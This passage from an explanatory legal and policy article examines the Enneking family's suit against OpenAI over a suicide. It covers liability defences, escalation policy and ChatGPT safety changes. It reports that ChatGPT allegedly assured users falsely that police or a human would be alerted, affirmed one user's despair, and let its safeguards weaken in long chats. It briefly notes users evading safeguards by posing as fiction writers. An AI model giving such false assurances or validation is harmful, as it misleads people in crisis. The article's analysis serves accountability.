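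Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 immunity, but even they have struggled with it in cases about design. When Meta argued that Section 230 barred a plaintiff's claims, Kuhl (2026) responded in *Minute Order* that the company was essentially reopening questions she had decided in 2023.

OpenAI may also find it awkward to rely on Section 230 and the First Amendment together. Describing ChatGPT's replies as its own speech would weaken the argument that they are information from someone else, which Section 230 requires. OpenAI could instead base its First Amendment defence on users' right to receive the replies, as Character.AI did.

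No court appears to have ruled yet on any of these defences in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. In the separate federal suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams's son, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on April 13, 2026, on whether his court should defer to the state cases, the Daily Journal (2026) reported.

### Can software deliberately aid a suicide?

The *McCollum* court interpreted section 401(a), the criminal law behind the family's negligence per se argument, narrowly, requiring active and intentional participation in the events leading to a particular death. A person who knew of Joshua's plan and sent him the messages he allegedly received could well meet that test, but it is much harder to apply to a company.

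A company normally forms an intention through the people who work for it. On the family's own account, no one at OpenAI was reading Joshua's messages. That helps to show that OpenAI was careless, but makes it difficult to show that it deliberately encouraged him. The family's lawyers also argued in *Garcia* that a chatbot's words lack the human intention needed for speech. If so, the words would seem to lack the intention needed for this crime too. Plaintiffs may plead alternative theories, but Schulman is likely to notice the tension between these arguments.

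A recent California law may help the family a little. Since January 1, 2026, a company that develops an AI system may not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI may dispute whether the law applies to a death in August 2025. Even if it does, it would not supply the missing intention, and OpenAI could still raise other defences, such as disputing causation.

Section 401(a) also raises a constitutional problem. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the parts of a similar law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it. The decision does not bind California courts, but OpenAI could cite it to argue that section 401(a) should cover only direct help.

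To win on this claim, the family would probably need documents showing that managers knew GPT-4o was encouraging suicidal users and chose to let it continue. Even then, knowing that some users would be harmed is not obviously the same as intending to aid one man's suicide. This is probably the weakest of the family's main theories, but Karen Enneking's product liability and ordinary negligence claims don't depend on it.

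### Do the terms of use defeat the claim?

OpenAI says its terms prohibited Adam Raine from asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. The terms also barred users from relying on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Gizmodo described two other rules he allegedly broke, which required a parent's permission and forbade users to bypass the safety measures.

The self-harm rule is a poor basis for calling such use unforeseeable, because a company that bans something presumably expects some people to try it. Under California law, a company also generally can't use a contract to avoid strict liability for a defective product that injures a consumer, or to excuse its own gross negligence or fraud. The warning about relying on output helps OpenAI more, because it supports an argument that Joshua should not have trusted ChatGPT's account of when the police would come, though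 few people in a crisis are likely to remember a sentence from the terms of use.

OpenAI could have a better defence in arguing that Joshua bypassed its safety measures. If he disguised his purpose, perhaps by claiming to be writing a story, the company could argue that he defeated a reasonable safeguard. The argument would be much weaker if he had openly said he was suicidal. Even a successful argument about misuse might only reduce the damages, since California juries can divide responsibility between a company and the person harmed.

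OpenAI could also argue that Joshua would have found the same information elsewhere, so getting it from ChatGPT may not have been a substantial factor in his death. His search history and earlier messages might show what he already knew. But the family also alleges that ChatGPT drew on months of his messages about despair, agreed with them, and assured him that help would come, none of which a web page would have done. This defence could therefore defeat the part of the family's account that concerns information, but it wouldn't address the rest.

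### How an adult's case differs

Because Joshua was an adult, Karen Enneking can't use some of the arguments available to the Raines. A child's parents can say that, if warned, they would have supervised the child or taken away access. Enneking has to show that a warning to Joshua himself would have made a difference, or that OpenAI should have contacted someone about him. Constitutional arguments about protecting minors don't help her either. Matthew Bergman, one of her lawyers, made one when he told Bloomberg Government that a minor has no constitutional right to be groomed by a "mechanistic predator".

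The terms of use also bind an adult more firmly than a minor, since California lets minors void many contracts. A jury may be more willing to assign part of the blame to an adult.

Autonomy is the hardest issue. An adult may have good reasons for not wanting his family or the police to know what he tells a chatbot, and a false alarm can do harm. Yet respect for Joshua's choices is a weak reason for doing nothing if, as the family alleges, he asked what would bring help and then acted on the answer. His age may also help his mother's case, because OpenAI can't plausibly say that she should have been supervising a 26-year-old's use of ChatGPT.

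## Alerting someone when a user plans suicide: OpenAI's policy and what it has changed

On August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued the company, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which explained what it did when ChatGPT users seemed to be in danger. The post described human review only for users planning to harm other people. When OpenAI detected such a user, it sent the conversation to a small team that could ban the account. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement". The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Instead it relied on ChatGPT, which it had trained to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to direct suicidal users in the US to the 988 crisis line.

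Joshua Enneking died that same month. ChatGPT had allegedly told him that specific, imminent plans would be reported to the police, which roughly matches OpenAI's policy on threats to others but contradicts its policy on suicide. ChatGPT may have confused the two policies. OpenAI's post appeared in the last week of August, probably too late for him to learn otherwise.

CNN reviewed parts of Zane Shamblin's chat logs, so the evidence of ChatGPT's false assurance to him doesn't come only from his parents' lawyers. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera report in *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready* that in July 2025 he asked ChatGPT whether it could really hand him over to a human. It replied that it couldn't and that the message promising one "pops up automatically".

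OpenAI also admitted in its post that the safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might give a helpline number at first and then, many messages later, an answer that broke its own rules. It said the software that blocks dangerous replies sometimes rated conversations as less serious than they were. OpenAI was not writing about Joshua, but the admission helps the Enneking family because he allegedly wrote to ChatGPT about suicide for months.

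### Was there a human review system?

OpenAI was using human reviewers two months before Joshua died, so Tech Justice Law's statement that "There was no human review system" that day is wrong if taken literally. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described a case from June 2025 in which software flagged a Canadian user's account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told no one.

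According to Mother Jones, the user had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Some staff debated going to the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. In February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

Another lawsuit offers further, weaker evidence. A woman who says ChatGPT fuelled her stalker's delusions alleges that an automated flag shut down his account in August 2025, the month Joshua died, and that OpenAI restored it after human review, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions*.

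The family's lawyers have a stronger claim if they mean that OpenAI had no human review for getting help to suicidal users. The August post mentions none. Their press release made a better allegation, that OpenAI could have flagged such messages for review and chose not to. The Canadian case supports the claim that it could have, because a company with reviewers, a threshold and a procedure for calling the police can't easily argue that reviewing Joshua's messages was impossible. OpenAI can still say that it deliberately left suicide out of that process to protect privacy. The Canadian case also shows that people can read alarming messages and still decide not to act.

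### Should the company tell anyone?

The case for escalation is strongest when a user describes a specific plan that he is about to carry out. There may be only hours to save his life, and the company may be the only one able to know, since friends can't see a private chat the way they can see a worrying post on social media.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes such a case. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know she was suicidal. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, which left her to make the call herself, and it is unclear whether she ever did. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need a connection to someone trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

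Supporters of escalation often compare ChatGPT with a therapist. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) said a human therapist would have had to report that Rottenberg was a danger to herself. Therapists do not always have such a duty: in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeal court found no duty to warn a suicidal patient's parents. But therapists may break confidentiality to prevent a suicide, and they know their patients, whereas OpenAI's reviewers know only what a user has typed.

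The main counterargument is privacy. Techdirt argued that holding companies liable for such deaths predictably produces "more surveillance, more snitching, and less privacy for everyone", because a company that fears lawsuits will read and report more chats.

Calling the police can also go wrong. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms and that police have often responded badly to reports. Police in the United States have killed people during welfare checks, and the danger is probably greater when officers expect a gun. Even a safe visit may achieve little. Shamblin's father asked for one in June 2025, and officers broke down his son's door. Shamblin told them he hadn't heard them knock, phoned his parents to apologise, and died five weeks later. His case doesn't show whether a visit on his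 last night would have saved him.

The risk that other users would stop confiding in ChatGPT, or switch to another chatbot, is harder to measure. It is a serious objection, but it doesn't fit Joshua's case well, because he allegedly expected the police and kept writing.

Much of the case against escalation concerns the police. Messaging a friend the user has chosen is less risky and intrusive. The Shamblins want a court to require alerts to emergency contacts and to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about suicide. Ending the conversation seems unwise, since it could leave someone alone at the worst moment. Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the chat. That needn't involve the police or relatives, but it would require many trained people.

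### How many alerts would there be?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people, as ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported. With the 900 million users NPR assumed in August 2026, the same rate would give 1.35 million.

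Suppose software detects 90% of the 1.2 million users and OpenAI sends an alert for everyone the software flags. The result then depends mostly on how often the software wrongly flags the other 798.8 million users. The error rates below are assumptions, not OpenAI's figures.

| Other users wrongly flagged | Correct alerts a week | False alerts a week | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
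| 1% | 1,080,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,080,000 | 798,800 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,080,000 | 79,880 | 93% |

Because so few users show signs of planning suicide, a detector that is right about 99% of ordinary users would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detection software to a test for a rare disease. This rarity also makes OpenAI's 0.15% estimate uncertain.

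Even the best row of the table has more than a million alerts a week, many of them for people who would not be in immediate danger. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 15 a week. Sending the police to everyone who shows signs of suicidal planning is unworkable.

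But the family's complaint concerns an imminent plan. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million describes such a plan, that is 12,000 people a week. Software that detected 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else would produce about 91,000 flags a week. Only 12% would be correct, so sending every flag straight to the police would be reckless. If OpenAI had people check the flags first, at five minutes each, it would need about 190 full-time reviewers. The error rate is optimistic and some cases would take far longer than five minutes, but a large company could afford several times that many reviewers. The number of users is therefore a good argument against automatic alerts, but a much weaker one against human review of the most urgent cases.

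### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT. The company said GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. After users complained that they missed GPT-4o, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, so the new default did not protect those who switched back.

The next change dealt with that gap. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that, whichever model the user had chosen, software would start moving conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. By late October, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. This would have covered a 26-year-old using GPT-4o if the software recognised his distress. OpenAI's October results don't include how often the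 software failed to recognise distress.

Parental controls followed that autumn. A parent who links accounts with a teenager may get an alert if software and human reviewers detect acute distress. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that Altman also said it might be "reasonable" to alert the authorities when minors express suicidal intent. Neither measure would have helped Joshua, who was an adult. The alerts have not always worked for teenagers either, according to a report covered by Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

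OpenAI also updated GPT-5 in early October, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. It tested the new version on suicide and self-harm in several ways:

- in real conversations, replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard became an estimated 65% less common;
- clinicians judging replies to difficult conversations, with a sample of 630, found 52% fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o;
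- on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated grading found that 91% of replies met the standard, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5;
- in difficult long conversations, the model was more than 95% reliable.

The comparison with GPT-4o matters most for the Enneking case. The improvement is large, but the new model still gave about half as many undesired answers as the old one on hard cases. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The 65% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common bad replies were before.

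OpenAI got the 91% by grading replies on several points, in conversations it had picked because they were likely to go wrong. ABC7 misread the figure as meaning that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time. The failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

The update applied to adults as well as teenagers, so it could have given Joshua better replies, but it would not have alerted anyone.

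### California's chatbot law

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably falls under the law because it keeps information about users between conversations and many of them confide in it. OpenAI could argue, however, that a general assistant is not a companion.

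A company covered by the law must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This applies to adults too, but the law doesn't require anyone to read the conversation or contact the police or a relative. OpenAI said ChatGPT was already giving out helpline numbers in August 2025. Even if the law had been in force then, it would not have required the escalation Joshua allegedly expected.

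### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. This protected users from that model's particular faults more reliably than safeguards that depend on software detecting a user's distress.

Two weeks later, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to treat it as imminent. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Joshua had allegedly described his plan in ample detail, but these rules concerned violence against others.

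OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, kept that distinction. The company would notify the police of an "imminent and credible" risk to other people, while ChatGPT would urge users at risk of suicide to seek emergency help themselves. The New Republic objected that OpenAI alone decides what counts as imminent and credible, and that the public has little insight into how it decides. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes one case in which OpenAI did act, reporting a man to the FBI for planning to kill his former girlfriend.

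On May 7, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first way for ChatGPT to alert someone about a suicidal adult. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then aim to look at the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but leaves out what the user wrote.

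Joshua was old enough to use the feature, and his family says he wrote to ChatGPT for hours on his last day, so an alert could have gone out in time. But he would have had to set it up beforehand, and someone would have had to agree to receive the alerts. The feature also shows that OpenAI can have people review conversations about suicide, at least for users who sign up.

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that users may not know the feature exists. The reporter asked her editor and several other users, and none had heard about it from ChatGPT. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told either. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work by voice and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no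 numbers. NPR didn't test whether alerts reach the contact.

Experts had mixed views. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple, and people in her focus groups had wanted something they could set up while thinking clearly. Wilcox called it a small step in the right direction but noted that a user can switch to another account and that a refusal from the chosen contact could add to the user's distress. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which makes them the least likely to nominate anyone.

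A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described a change that users don't have to sign up for. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. ChatGPT might then refuse a question, like the one Joshua allegedly asked about a firearm, that looks harmless on its own but not after weeks of messages about suicide.

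In OpenAI's tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

OpenAI's latest changes, announced on October 30, again focus on violence. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not break down its 200 or so police referrals, so it is unclear whether any concerned suicide. The company plans to publish its first regular safety report in early 2027, with data on the second half of 2026.
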